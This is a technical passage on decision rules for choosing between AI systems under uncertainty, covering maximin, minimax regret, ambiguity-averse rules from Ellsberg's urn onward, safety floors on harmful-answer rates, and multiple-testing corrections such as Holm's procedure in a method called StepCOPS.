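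A chooser who can't estimate $p$ may still know that it is below one half, which is enough to prefer B to A. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein (2024) recommends this kind of *breakeven analysis* to regulators who can bound an uncertain quantity but can't say which values within the bounds are more likely.

A single unlikely scenario can also determine the choice. Suppose someone adds a fourth suite of legal questions in a language that one user in 10,000 speaks, and A scores 65 on it, B 71 and C 75. The lowest scores are now 65, 71 and 68, so the choice moves from A to B, although the candidates' expected values have hardly changed. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, who defends maximin for some environmental decisions, would consider only realistic threats. But Sunstein points out that dismissing a threat as unrealistic already requires a judgement about its probability.

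When nobody knows the right weights, choosing by expected value with equal weights is no more neutral than choosing by the worst case, because the result depends on how the test's designers happened to divide the tasks. The overall scores give each suite a weight of one third. If the designers had split suite 3 into three smaller suites with the same results, those would make up three fifths of the average, and A would beat B by 78.6 to 77.4.

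Keeping the incumbent has a worst case too. If the incumbent scores 76 on the first two suites and 70 on the third, its worst result is 70, compared with 78 for A and 72 for B, so a maximin chooser should replace it. A committee that lists every way a new system could fail but treats keeping the incumbent as safe applies the rule to only some of its options.

### Maximin in regulation

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, has examined whether regulators should follow the rule. Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls it in general "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" because it is likely to reduce well-being. The article allows for exceptions of four kinds:

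- The worst cases are very bad and reasonably likely.
- They are very unlikely, but so bad that avoiding them is still worth the cost on average.
- The distribution has fat tails, so that very bad outcomes are more probable than merely bad ones.
- Nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes at all.

In the first two cases, an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would already favour eliminating the worst case, so maximin adds nothing. Only the last supports maximin as a separate rule, though the fat-tailed case partly supports it because the probabilities of extreme events are so hard to estimate.

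The 2024 essay looks more closely at decisions without probabilities, starting from Rawls. He thought maximin reasonable if the chooser can't estimate likelihoods, cares little for gains above the guaranteed minimum, and would find the worst outcomes of the other options intolerable. Sunstein replies that if people care little for the gains, the advice is nearly trivial, because anyone would give up almost nothing to avoid a possible catastrophe. In real regulation, the gains given up are seldom that small. With AI, eliminating every worst case would also eliminate very large gains in money, health and safety.

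Economists often object that only someone with infinite risk aversion would follow maximin. Sunstein replies that a person who has no probabilities isn't turning down favourable odds. This is right when the probabilities are completely unknown, but Sunstein also thinks that regulators are rarely that uncertain and can usually put some limits on the probabilities. Most developers choosing between tested models probably can too, because they have at least some records of what users ask for.

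Sunstein suggests comparing the sizes of the gains and losses even when their probabilities are unknown. Suppose one option could turn out anywhere from -5 to 10 and another from -6 to 15. Someone using maximin would take the first because its worst outcome is better. That makes sense if the difference between -5 and -6 is a matter of life and death, but not if it is trivial and the extra 5 points of possible gain are valuable. A society that pays to eliminate each of a thousand remote catastrophes may also have no money left for a serious hazard with a 90% chance of occurring.

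Sunstein supports maximin when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, neither option offers vastly larger gains, and following the rule doesn't itself cause very large losses. For ordinary office work, these conditions provide little support for choosing A, since a pass rate of 72% would not be catastrophic. The case for A would be stronger if the third suite measured how often a system refuses to help build a weapon, although the chooser could then set a minimum score for that suite instead.

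### Minimax regret

Savage's alternative was to compare each option with the best one available in the same scenario. The *minimax-regret rule* selects the option that solves

$$\min_c \max_s \left[\max_d w(d,s)-w(c,s)\right]$$

The term in brackets is the regret from choosing $c$ in scenario $s$. On the first suite the best result is C's 90, so A's 80 has a regret of 10. The full set is:

| Candidate | Regret on suite 1 | Regret on suite 2 | Regret on suite 3 | Largest regret |
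|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 6 | **6** |
| C | 0 | 1 | 10 | 10 |

B wins because it is never far behind the best candidate. The rule is less cautious than maximin because it counts missed gains as well as bad results. A's weakness on suite 1 gives it a regret of 10, even though it doesn't affect A's worst score.

A scenario in which every candidate does badly also has less influence under minimax regret. Suppose someone adds a suite so hard that A passes 4% of it, B 5% and C 6%. These are now each candidate's worst result, so a maximin chooser picks C for a 1-point lead over B. The regrets on that suite are only 2, 1 and 0, so the largest regrets don't change and minimax regret still selects B. As Manski notes, the two rules agree when the best achievable value is the same in every scenario.

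But under minimax regret, the choice between two candidates can depend on a third that the chooser rejects. Suppose the scenarios are all the true values within two standard errors of the scores, so that A is worth 78 to 80, B 77 to 85 and C 72 to 88. A's largest regret is 10, which occurs if A is worth 78 and C is worth 88. B's is 11 and C's is 13, so the rule selects A. If the developer withdraws C, A's largest regret falls to 7 and B's to 3, so the rule selects B. With C available, A and B both have their largest regret when C is worth 88, so the one with the higher lower bound has the smaller regret. Without C, each can have regret only relative to the other, and B could be up to 7 points better than A but at most 3 points worse.

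The statistician Herman Chernoff considered this a very serious defect in 1954, because an option that nobody wants should not affect the choice among the others. Manski replies that the inconsistency matters only if it does harm, and that no other option matches or beats a unique minimax-regret choice in every scenario. This shows that the rule avoids clear mistakes, but not whether A or B is the right answer here. Anyone using the rule should at least settle the list of candidates before seeing the scores.

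### When the highest score minimises the largest regret

A chooser can also apply minimax regret to the testing procedure before any results come in. They average the regret over all possible test results for each possible set of true values, then choose the procedure with the smallest worst average. With two or three candidates, the average regret is largest when the gap in true value is moderate.

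If both candidates attempt $n$ pass-or-fail tasks and the chooser takes the higher scorer, average regret is highest when their true success rates differ by about three quarters of the standard error of the difference in scores. Average regret is then about $0.12/\sqrt n$. With 100 tasks each, the chooser therefore loses at most about 1.2 percentage points on average, whatever the true success rates are.

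*ELEVEN* (Schlag, 2006) takes its title from a result of this kind. For two options with outcomes between 0 and 1, a total of 11 tests is enough to limit the error to 5%, meaning an average loss of 0.05 on that scale. The probability of choosing the worse option can still be close to one half when the two are nearly equal. So few tests are enough because choosing the worse option in that case loses very little.

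The highest-score rule has the smallest possible worst-case regret when two options are compared on equal numbers of pass-or-fail tests. If the results are grades between 0 and 1, the exact theorem requires the chooser to first turn each grade into a random pass or fail, so that 0.7 becomes a pass with 70% probability. Stoye (2009), in *Minimax regret treatment choice with finite samples*, found that simply comparing averages comes close to the optimum in many cases, but can be much worse in very small samples and under some ways of allocating the tests. *A Note on Minimax Regret Rules with Multiple Treatments in Finite Samples* (2025) extends the exact result to any finite number of options with matched tests.

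A, B and C do not meet the condition of equal testing. Masten's *Minimax-regret treatment rules with many treatments* (2023) calculates the worst-case regret of several rules for small, uneven tests of two options. The highest-score rule had a worst-case regret of 0.071 with three tests of each option, and 0.143 with five tests of one and one of the other. Adding tests of only one option could even increase its worst-case regret. A rule that first shrinks each pass rate towards one half had a worst-case regret of 0.108 in the five-and-one case, and was usually the best of the rules compared. For the three candidates, it gives A 78.6, B 79.5 and C 77.3, so B wins again. Nobody had derived the exact minimax-regret rule for uneven tests, so the shrinkage rule is a reasonable approximation.

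A rule that is optimal under one design can perform very badly under another. Stoye also derived the best rule for choosing between two options when a coin toss decides which option gets each test. The chooser must commit to the rule before seeing how many tests each option gets. The rule subtracts half of each option's number of tests from its number of passes and picks the option with the larger result. Suppose one option passes 550 of 1,000 tests and the other passes 99 of 100. The results are 50 and 49, so the chooser takes the option with a 55% pass rate over the one with 99%. Masten explains that the rule is optimal only for someone who commits to it in advance. Fair coin tosses would almost never split the tests so unevenly, so the bad choice in this case barely affects the rule's average performance.

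The theorems also assume that the tests resemble the eventual use and that chance decided which option faced which task. Manski illustrates a failure of the second assumption with records of young male offenders in Utah. Judges had sent 11% of them to residential confinement. Within two years, 23% of the confined group had committed no new offence, compared with 41% of the others. The highest-score rule favours no confinement, but judges may have confined the boys who were most likely to reoffend.

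If we assume nothing about how each group would have fared under the other sentence, confining everyone could lead to anywhere from 3% to 92% of offenders staying out of trouble, and confining nobody to between 36% and 47%. A maximin chooser would confine nobody, because the worst case is then 36% rather than 3%. A minimax-regret chooser would confine everyone, because the largest possible regret is then 45 points, compared with 55 for confining nobody. This calculation counts only reoffending and leaves out the harm of confinement itself. If the authorities could split offenders between the two sentences, the largest regret would fall to about 25 points. A company whose staff decide which AI system gets each task has records with the same flaw, and minimax regret could lead it to choose the system it knows least about.

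The best rule also depends on how the chooser weighs large losses against small ones. Treatment choice results like Schlag's and Stoye's assume a chooser who minimises average regret, so a 1% chance of losing 10 points counts the same as a 10% chance of losing 1. *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* (2022) considers a chooser who minimises average squared regret, which gives large losses more weight. The best rule for that chooser divides users between the two options, and the leader's share rises smoothly with its measured lead. Giving everyone the leader often takes much more data to achieve the same guarantee.

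Some buyers care less about average performance than about how a system does on, say, its worst tenth of tasks. Guggenberger, Mehta and Pavlov (2026), in *Minimax regret treatment rules with finite samples*, study choices based on such a quantile. They compare a new option with an existing one whose quantile the chooser already knows, with outcomes again between 0 and 1. If the known quantile is above one half, the only minimax-regret rule is never to switch, and if it is below one half, always switching is optimal. The test results make no difference in either case, so minimax regret can also lead choosers to disregard evidence, which was Savage's criticism of maximin.

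## What can a chooser do when no single prior is justified?

The Bayesian expected-value rule selects B if candidates like these average above 76.7, and A if they average less. Suppose all the developer's earlier candidates averaged 76, the most recent ones averaged 78, and nobody can say which group is the better guide. A robust Bayesian rule lets the chooser use every prior mean from 76 to 78 instead of settling on one.

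Many statisticians would see no need for this. A chooser who can't decide between 76 and 78 can use 77, which means choosing B. The best-known argument against using the midpoint is a thought experiment about an urn.

### Ellsberg's urn

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball, and a player compares four bets:

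| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 |

People very often prefer I to II and IV to III, but no single assignment of probabilities is consistent with both choices. Preferring I to II means treating red as more likely than black. Preferring IV to III means treating "black or yellow" as more likely than "red or yellow", and since yellow is in both, this means treating black as more likely than red.

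The choices also violate Savage's *sure-thing principle*, that outcomes shared by two options should not affect the choice between them. Bets I and II pay the same on yellow, and so do III and IV, so a player who prefers I to II should prefer III to IV. Some people, including Savage himself, wanted to keep their choices after thinking them over.

The rules of the previous section don't explain the pattern either. Every bet pays $0 at worst and $100 at best, so someone using maximin on the payoffs would be indifferent, and the regrets are the same in both pairs. Bets I and IV differ from the other two because the player knows their chances of winning, which are one third and two thirds. Ellsberg called the quality of the other two bets "ambiguity" and said it depends on the amount, type, reliability and unanimity of the information. Even plentiful evidence can be ambiguous if it conflicts,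 as the developer's two averages do.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, dispute that these choices are reasonable. They argue that people are misapplying a wariness that serves them well in ordinary life, where whoever offers a bet with unknown odds may have fixed them. Nobody can fix the odds in a laboratory urn once the player has seen how it works. On this account, a vendor's motives give a buyer good reason to be wary of results the vendor selected, but ambiguity alone does not.

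### Judging by the least favourable prior

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a paper published in 1989, worked out what someone must be like to choose as Ellsberg's players do. Let $f$ and $g$ be two options, $u$ the value placed on outcomes, and $C$ a set of probability distributions. The person likes $f$ at least as much as $g$ exactly when

$$\min_{P\in C}\mathrm{E}_P[u(f)]\;\ge\;\min_{P\in C}\mathrm{E}_P[u(g)]$$

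This is Gamma-maximin. In the urn, $C$ contains every share of black balls from zero to two thirds. The lowest chances of winning are then 1/3 for bet I, 0 for II, 1/3 for III and 2/3 for IV, so the rule prefers I to II and IV to III, as people commonly do.

Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that a person chooses in this way if and only if their preferences meet certain conditions. Two of the conditions are distinctive, and the rest are ordinary: the person can rank all options consistently, has no sudden jumps in preference, and never rejects an option for one that is worse whatever happens.

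Under *uncertainty aversion*, a person who is indifferent between two options likes a mixture of them at least as much as either one. Bets on black and on yellow each have an unknown chance of winning. But if the player tosses a coin to decide which bet to make, the chance of winning is one third, however many balls are black.

Under *certainty-independence*, mixing two options with the same sure outcome never reverses the preference between them. Standard theory requires this for mixtures with any option, not just a sure outcome. Gilboa and Schmeidler relaxed the requirement because a mixture can be a hedge. For example, a player may prefer a bet on red to a bet on black. If a coin toss decides whether each bet is replaced with a bet on yellow, the mixture of black and yellow has a known one-in-three chance of winning, while the chance for red and yellow could be as low as one in six, so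 the player's preference may reverse.

The theorem describes choices, so the set of priors $C$ need not match the evidence. Two choosers could read the same records but act as though they had different sets of priors because one is more cautious than the other.

For the three candidates, the chooser applies the posterior-mean formula once for each prior, keeping the standard deviation at 2:

| Candidate | Prior mean 76 | Prior mean 77 | Prior mean 78 | Lowest expected value | Largest regret |
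|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 78.82 | 78.88 | 78.94 | **78.82** | 0.56 |
| B | 78.50 | 79.00 | 79.50 | 78.50 | **0.32** |
| C | 76.80 | 77.60 | 78.40 | 76.80 | 2.02 |

Gamma-maximin selects A, while minimax regret selects B. Regret here is how far a candidate's expected value falls below that of the best candidate under the same prior.

### Why the two rules disagree

Every candidate's expected value rises with the prior mean, so all three expected values are lowest when the prior mean is 76. Gamma-maximin therefore selects the same candidate as the Bayesian rule with that prior mean. Whether the upper end of the range is 78 or 90 doesn't affect the choice.

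Minimax regret favours B, because B is at most 0.32 points behind A (if the prior mean is 76), while A could be 0.56 points behind B (if the mean is 78). B's advantage over A changes by the same amount for each point of the prior mean, so the rule favours whichever system is better at the midpoint, and a chooser who averaged 76 and 78 would make the same choice.

A developer that has promised customers a certain level of performance might care most about the outcome if candidates of this kind are poor as a group, and so choose A. A developer that will have to explain passing over a better system has more reason to choose B. The stakes are small, since neither choice gives up more than 0.56 points of expected value under any prior in the set. If the chooser could give B to 63% of users and A to the rest, the largest regret would fall to 0.20.

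### Between the best guess and the worst case

Under Gamma-maximin, a chooser who is almost sure that the mean is 78 but can't exclude 76 makes the same choice as one who has no idea. Several other rules give the worst prior only some of the weight.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed combining the worst case with the best. With $\hat v(m)$ for a candidate's expected value when the prior mean is $m$, and $h$ for the weight on the worst case, the chooser maximises

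$$h\,\min_m \hat v(m)+(1-h)\,\max_m \hat v(m)$$

A wins if $h$ is above 0.63. Ellsberg's own rule combines the worst case with a best estimate $m_0$, weighted by the chooser's confidence $t$ in that estimate:

$$t\,\hat v(m_0)+(1-t)\,\min_m \hat v(m)$$

With 77 as the best estimate, the rule selects B if the chooser's confidence is above 0.73. Ellsberg pointed out that it tends to favour familiar practices over innovations, because people think, perhaps wrongly, that they know the odds of what they already do.

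Ellsberg also anticipated the main objection, that the rule counts bad possibilities twice because the best estimate should already include them at their proper weight. He replied that the estimate may deserve little trust, and that a conservative person with a lot at stake can sensibly prefer an option whose expected value hardly depends on it. This reply is strongest if the person has no way to weigh the priors. If they can say how much more credible 78 is than 76, they can put those weights into a single prior, and any further caution is a matter of taste.

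Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, accept this and separate the taste from the belief. The chooser gives each prior a weight $\mu(m)$ and maximises

$$\sum_m \mu(m)\,\phi\big(\hat v(m)\big)$$

The weights describe what the chooser believes, and the curve $\phi$ describes how much they dislike not knowing which prior is right. If $\phi$ is a straight line, the rule maximises ordinary expected value. The more $\phi$ bends downwards, the more a low expected value under one prior counts against a candidate, and in the limit the rule becomes Gamma-maximin.

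With $\phi(x)=-e^{-ax}$ and equal weight on 76 and 78, B wins if $a$ is below about 1, and A wins if it is above. Someone with $a=1$ is averse enough to trade a candidate whose expected value is equally likely to be 78 or 80 for one whose expected value is certain to be 78.57.

But equal weights leave out the evidence that the scores provide about the group mean. If the three candidates are typical of their group, their scores are about nine times as probable under a mean of 78 as under a mean of 76. A chooser who started with equal weights should now put 90% on 78, and A would win only if $a$ were above about 5.4. A Gamma-maximin chooser who updates each prior separately never uses this evidence, because the prior with mean 76 stays in the set however improbable the scores are under it. This is a good reason to prefer the smooth rule whenever the chooser can defend some starting weights.

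*Model and Predictive Uncertainty* (Denti and Pomatto, 2022) gives the smooth rule a foundation for the case where the chooser believes enough data would reveal the right model. Uncertainty about an average fits this case well, since records of enough comparable candidates would reveal that average.

### When every model is only an approximation

The rules so far assume that one of the priors is right. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, the economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent distinguish uncertainty about how to weigh several models from uncertainty about how each model is wrong. An example of the second kind is that true values might not follow a normal distribution, whatever mean the chooser gives it.

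Their approach to the second problem starts from one model $q$ and considers every other distribution $p$, at a price that rises with its distance from $q$. A candidate with true value $v$ is then worth

$$\min_p\big\{\mathrm{E}_p[v]+\lambda R(p\,\|\,q)\big\}$$

$R$ is the *relative entropy*, a measure of how far $p$ differs from $q$, which is zero if they are the same. A large $\lambda$ makes departures expensive, so it suits a chooser who trusts the model. When $q$ is normal with mean $\hat v$ and variance $\tau^2$, the least favourable $p$ is the same bell curve moved down by $\tau^2/\lambda$. The price of that move is $\tau^2/2\lambda$, so the candidate is worth

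$$\hat v-\frac{\tau^2}{2\lambda}$$

After the tests, the variance of the true value is 0.24 for A, 2 for B and 3.2 for C. With a prior mean of 77, the chooser picks B if $\lambda$ is above 7.5 and A if it is below. The formula resembles a lower bound, but it subtracts a multiple of the variance from the posterior mean, whereas a lower bound subtracts a multiple of the standard error from the score.

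For a single model, this criterion ranks candidates exactly as an expected-utility maximiser with a particular kind of risk aversion would, so an observer couldn't tell from the choice whether the developer distrusted the model or just disliked variable results.

Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, combine both kinds of doubt. The chooser has a set $Q$ of *structured models*, which have some scientific or practical reason behind them, but fears that none is correct. The remaining distributions, which they call unstructured, have no such backing and serve only to protect against errors in the structured ones. The criterion is

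$$\min_{q\in Q}\,\min_p\big\{\mathrm{E}_p[v]+\lambda R(p\,\|\,q)\big\}$$

If $\lambda$ is infinite, only the structured models count and the rule is Gamma-maximin. A Gamma-maximin chooser dislikes ambiguity about which model is right but is neutral about the possibility that all of them are wrong.

With the priors from 76 to 78 as the structured models and $\lambda=2$, candidates A, B and C are worth 78.8, 78.0 and 76.0, and A's lead over B grows from 0.3 points to 0.8. The theory doesn't determine $\lambda$, but a chooser can judge a proposed value by the errors it guards against. At $\lambda=2$, these are overestimates of about 0.1 points for A, 1 point for B and 1.6 points for C.

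Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues also distinguish what a person can firmly conclude from what they choose. One option is firmly better only if its penalised value is higher under every structured model. With $\lambda=2$, A is ahead of B at a prior mean of 76 but behind it at 78, so the chooser can't firmly rank them. They still have to choose, so they apply the criterion, which resolves such cases cautiously and selects A.

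### Leaving more than one candidate permissible

A chooser can also leave the choice between some candidates open. *Maximality* permits a candidate unless some other candidate has a higher expected value under every prior in the set. *E-admissibility* permits a candidate only if it is best under at least one prior. Both rules eliminate C, which has a lower expected value than A under every prior, and both permit A and B.

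Maximality and E-admissibility can differ when there are three or more candidates. *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, 2003) gives an example that we can restate for AI systems. One system is worth 100 on programming work and nothing on legal work, a second is the reverse, and a third is worth 40 on both. Programming will make up between 25 and 75% of the work, and legal work the rest. Each specialist could be worth as little as 25, so Gamma-maximin selects the generalist. But under every prior, at least one specialist is worth 50 or more, so the generalist is never best and E-admissibility rules it out. Maximality permits it, because neither specialist beats it under every prior.

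Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, uses a similar case to argue for E-admissibility. If the chooser assigns users at random to the two specialists, the average value is 50 whatever the mix of work, which beats the generalist's 40. This argument is no longer persuasive when users can't be split between systems, because a buyer who can install only one might reasonably prefer a certain 40 to a value between 25 and 75.

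Troffaes also shows that the Gamma-maximin choice is always permissible under maximality, so the two rules conflict less than they might seem to. An advantage of rules like maximality, which can permit several options, is that they permit more as beliefs become vaguer, so the chooser can see how much depends on the prior. But Gamma-maximin usually selects a single option even in complete ignorance.

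The chooser still needs a way to decide between A and B. The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed keeping only the E-admissible options and then choosing among them by a measure of security. If that measure is the lowest expected value, his rule selects A here, but in the other example it would choose between the specialists. Another common policy is to keep the incumbent unless a rival is better under every prior. This avoids the cost of switching, but the choice between A and B would then depend on which was already in use.

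More testing is the most useful response if there is time. If B attempted another 115 tasks and its overall score stayed at 81, B would have the highest expected value under every prior from 76 to 78. If its score fell below about 79.7, A would have the highest expected value under all of those priors. Both candidates would remain permissible only if the score landed in between.

### Who picks the priors?

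With Gamma-maximin, whoever sets the lower end of the range largely decides the outcome. The rule chooses A if the lower end is 76, but B if it is 76.8. Someone who wants A can argue that an average of 76 is conceivable, which is hard to refute. Minimax regret has the same weakness, since it chooses A if the range is extended down to 75.

Ellsberg thought that people might find the lower limit of reasonable expectations easier to state than a best guess, which could change from hour to hour. That may be true of some decisions, but here the chooser would need to know the lower limit to within a point. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues take the set of models as given, as a climate policymaker does with existing climate models, but a release team seldom has such a list.

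Past records can supply a range for the prior mean. For example, if 25 earlier candidates had an average score of 77 and a standard deviation of 2.8, the 95% interval for the mean would be about 75.9 to 78.1. If sampling error were the only doubt, though, the chooser could allow for it with one slightly wider prior centred on 77. A set of priors makes more sense when the chooser is unsure which records are relevant, as in the conflict between the old average and the recent one.

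A Bayesian doesn't avoid this problem, since someone also has to pick the single prior. Under any of these rules, the chooser can report the threshold of 76.7. People who disagree about the prior can then see whether their disagreement affects the choice, and argue about that one number.

### Changing plans and declining free information

The most serious objection concerns decisions made in stages. In the urn example, suppose a player can pay a small fee to receive an extra $100 if the ball is yellow. The player then learns whether it is yellow and, if it isn't, bets on red or black.

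Before the draw, a typical Ellsberg player who has paid the fee plans to bet on black, because "black or yellow" has a known chance. One who hasn't paid plans to bet on red. Once both learn that the ball isn't yellow, they face the same decision, since the fee is already spent and neither can win the extra prize. If they follow their plans, they bet differently only because one of them paid a fee that no longer matters. If they instead update each prior separately, both would prefer red, which has at least a one in three chance, while black might have none, so the player who paid would abandon the plan to bet on black.

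A player who foresees this may prefer not to hear the news. If the player who paid hears it, they will switch to red, and "red or yellow" could be worth as little as $33. Otherwise they can commit to "black or yellow", which is worth $67 on average, so they would pay up to $33 to avoid free information. Al-Najjar and Weinstein regard all three kinds of behaviour as absurd and conclude that the original choices can't have been rational.

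Siniscalchi (2009), in *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, replies that this behaviour results from trade-offs that arise naturally under ambiguity. The bet on black and the prize for yellow hedge each other, and a player who will switch after hearing the news loses the hedge, so refusing to listen is a way of keeping to the plan. A release team can do better by writing down, before the tests, which choice it will make for each result. It can then use all the data, although it may later want to depart from the plan.

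Another remedy is to add priors to the set until plans and later choices agree. In the urn, this requires including a prior under which every ball is red, although the player knows that only 30 of the 90 are. The player would then prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow" from the start. The player's plans and choices are now consistent, but they no longer show the pattern that the theory was supposed to explain.

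The objection doesn't affect the choice between A and B. A prior mean of 76 is the least favourable for every candidate, before and after any further test of B, so a Gamma-maximin chooser behaves throughout like a Bayesian with that prior, keeping to their plans and never gaining by refusing free test results. The problem arises when candidates have different worst priors, as the programming and legal specialists do, because news about the mix of work can then undo a hedge.

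## Should safety be a minimum requirement or part of the score?

The rules so far rank candidates by a single number, but most choosers care both about how well a system works and about how often it does something dangerous. Suppose the chooser also sent A, B and C requests for dangerous help, such as instructions for making a weapon, and counted the harmful answers:

| Candidate | Usefulness score | Dangerous requests | Harmful answers | Failure rate | 95% upper bound on failure rate |
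|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 79 | 8,000 | 1 | 0.01% | 0.06% |
| B | 81 | 4,000 | 20 | 0.50% | 0.73% |
| C | 80 | 1,000 | 0 | 0% | 0.30% |

The chooser could score each candidate by a weighted sum of usefulness and safety. Or they could set a *safety floor*, choose the most useful candidate among those the tests have shown to be safer than the floor, and keep the incumbent if none passes.

### How usefulness buys back danger

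If a candidate's safety score is the percentage of dangerous requests it refused, and safety and usefulness have equal weight, then A gets 89.5, B 90.25 and C 90. The chooser therefore releases B, which gave harmful answers 40 times as often as A. The difference between 1 harmful answer in 8,000 and 1 in 200 is only half a point on a percentage scale, so B's 2-point lead in usefulness outweighs it.

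With more weight on safety, a less safe system needs a higher usefulness score to win, but it can still win. If safety gets 90% of the weight, C beats B, but a new version of B that scored 85 on usefulness would win again with the same failure rate. A can't win at any weight, because C has the better raw result on both measures. The weighted sum doesn't reflect that C has faced only 1,000 dangerous requests, while A has faced 8,000.

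Trading safety for usefulness can be rational. Suppose that 1 request in 1,000 is dangerous. Over a million requests, B would complete about 20,000 more ordinary tasks than A and give about 5 more harmful answers. B is then the better choice if a harmful answer does less damage than about 4,100 failed tasks. Someone who knows how much damage a harmful answer does can calculate the right weights, but few people who pick round-number weights have worked out what they imply. Equal weights, for example, treat one harmful answer as being as bad as 1,000 failed tasks if 1 request in 1,000 is dangerous, and as bad as 100,000 failed tasks if only 1 request in 100,000 is.

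A minimum safety requirement also implies how much harm the chooser would accept for more usefulness. If the chooser allows a failure rate of up to 0.1% to gain 2 points of usefulness, they are treating a harmful answer as no worse than about 20,000 failed tasks. But the chooser can set the requirement with only a rough idea of the damage, and a dangerous candidate that fails it can't make up for that by being much more useful. This matters most when the damage could be enormous, or when it falls on people who get none of the benefit.

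A minimum safety requirement rejects any candidate that fails it, however useful, but its weakness is that it ignores differences in safety among the candidates that pass. If the maximum failure rate is 0.1%, a candidate with a rate of 0.09% is chosen over one with a rate of 0.001% if it is slightly more useful. The chooser can avoid this by also applying a penalty for expected harm when comparing the candidates that pass.

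The AI system already in use should also have to meet the minimum safety requirement. In the inventory system that Huang and colleagues built, the current restocking policy must qualify again at each update by comparison with a reference policy, which the manager can specify for the coming period.

### How many clean trials a floor takes

Suppose a candidate gives a harmful answer with probability $p$ on each independent trial. The chance of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

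$$(1-p)^n=0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

This is often called the *rule of three*. C's 1,000 clean trials are compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.3%, so C hasn't shown that it meets a 0.1% floor. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials, and 1 in a million takes 3 million. Each failure raises the requirement:

| Failures observed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
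|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 | 78,000 |

These are the numbers needed when the trials are independent. Thirty thousand rewordings of 300 requests would show much less.

A test of the minimum length also rejects many safe candidates. A candidate with a true failure rate of 1 in 20,000, half of what the floor allows, has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. To have a 95% chance, its true rate would have to be about 1 in 585,000. A longer test that tolerates some failures rejects fewer safe candidates. With 195,000 trials, the chooser can allow up to 12 failures, and the candidate with half the permitted rate passes 81% of the time.

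The choice between the three candidates depends on whether the tests must show that a candidate is unsafe to reject it or that it is safe to accept it. If the chooser rejects a candidate only when the tests show that its failure rate is above 0.1%, B is rejected and C wins with a usefulness of 80. If the tests must show that each candidate's failure rate is below 0.1%, only A passes. The second version applies the lower-bound rule to safety alone, so unlike a rule that covers everything, it doesn't require certainty about A's usefulness. The table also shows why the chooser should test C further, since it could still qualify with a few thousand more clean trials.

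### Correcting for many candidates

A 95% bound lets a candidate whose failure rate is exactly at the limit pass 5% of the time. If 24 such candidates take independent tests, the chance that at least one passes is 71%. If a developer instead retests one such candidate, it has a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten fresh attempts.

The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the permitted error by the number of candidates. For each candidate, the chooser calculates a *p-value*, the probability that a candidate exactly at the limit would do at least as well as this one did. With 24 candidates, a candidate passes only if its p-value is at most 0.05/24, or about 0.002. The chance of passing any unsafe candidate is then at most 5%, even if the candidates' results are correlated. For a floor of 1 in 10,000, each candidate needs about 62,000 clean trials, about twice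 as many as a single candidate would need if tested alone.

*Holm's procedure* gives the same guarantee and passes at least as many candidates. The chooser sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/24, the second with 0.05/23 and so on, stopping at the first failure. To see why the guarantee holds, suppose that $u$ of the candidates are unsafe. Until the procedure passes an unsafe candidate, all $u$ of them remain, so the threshold is at most $0.05/u$. Passing one therefore requires at least one of the $u$ unsafe candidates to have a p-value that low, and the probability of this is at most $u\times 0.05/u$, or 5%.

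The successive thresholds for the three systems are 0.017, 0.025 and 0.05. A's p-value is 0.003, so it passes the first. C's is 0.37, so it fails the second and the procedure stops. C would need about 3,700 clean trials in total to pass at the second threshold. If it did, the chooser would still need one of the earlier rules to decide whether C's score of 80 on 100 tasks makes it more useful than A.

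### StepCOPS

Shihab and colleagues use Holm's procedure in StepCOPS, their method for choosing between language-model configurations. Its floor is a quality score instead of a failure rate. For each candidate, the method uses the 10th-percentile score, which separates the worst tenth of the candidate's answers from the rest.

The 24 candidates were six open-weight models, of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, each run with every combination of two system prompts and two decoding settings. One prompt was neutral and the other asked for safe handling of harmful requests. The questions came from 11 benchmarks covering safety, toxicity, truthfulness, factuality and whether the model refuses the right requests. Three judge models rated each answer from 0 to 100. The answer's score was the median rating minus a fifth of the gap between the highest and lowest, so it lost points when the judges disagreed.

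The choice has four steps:

1. On 4,000 prompts, the method proposes a floor for each candidate, the score that 7.5% of its answers fall below.
2. On 2,500 fresh prompts, it counts how many answers fall below the proposed floor. If the floor were above the candidate's true 10th percentile, at least 250 would be expected, so a much lower count is evidence that the floor holds.
3. Holm's procedure determines which of the 24 floors to certify.
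4. The chooser takes the candidate with the highest certified floor, or abstains if no certified floor reaches a minimum set in advance.

Because the prompts in the second step are fresh, the certificate remains valid however the proposals were made.

In a worked example, one configuration had a proposed floor of 62.4, and 209 of its 2,500 fresh answers fell below it, giving a p-value of 0.0029. The threshold under the Bonferroni correction is 0.0021, so the configuration narrowly fails. Under Holm's procedure, nine other candidates have already passed, so the threshold has risen to 0.05/15, or 0.0033, and the configuration passes. It also has the highest certified floor, so using Holm's procedure instead of the Bonferroni correction changes which configuration is chosen.

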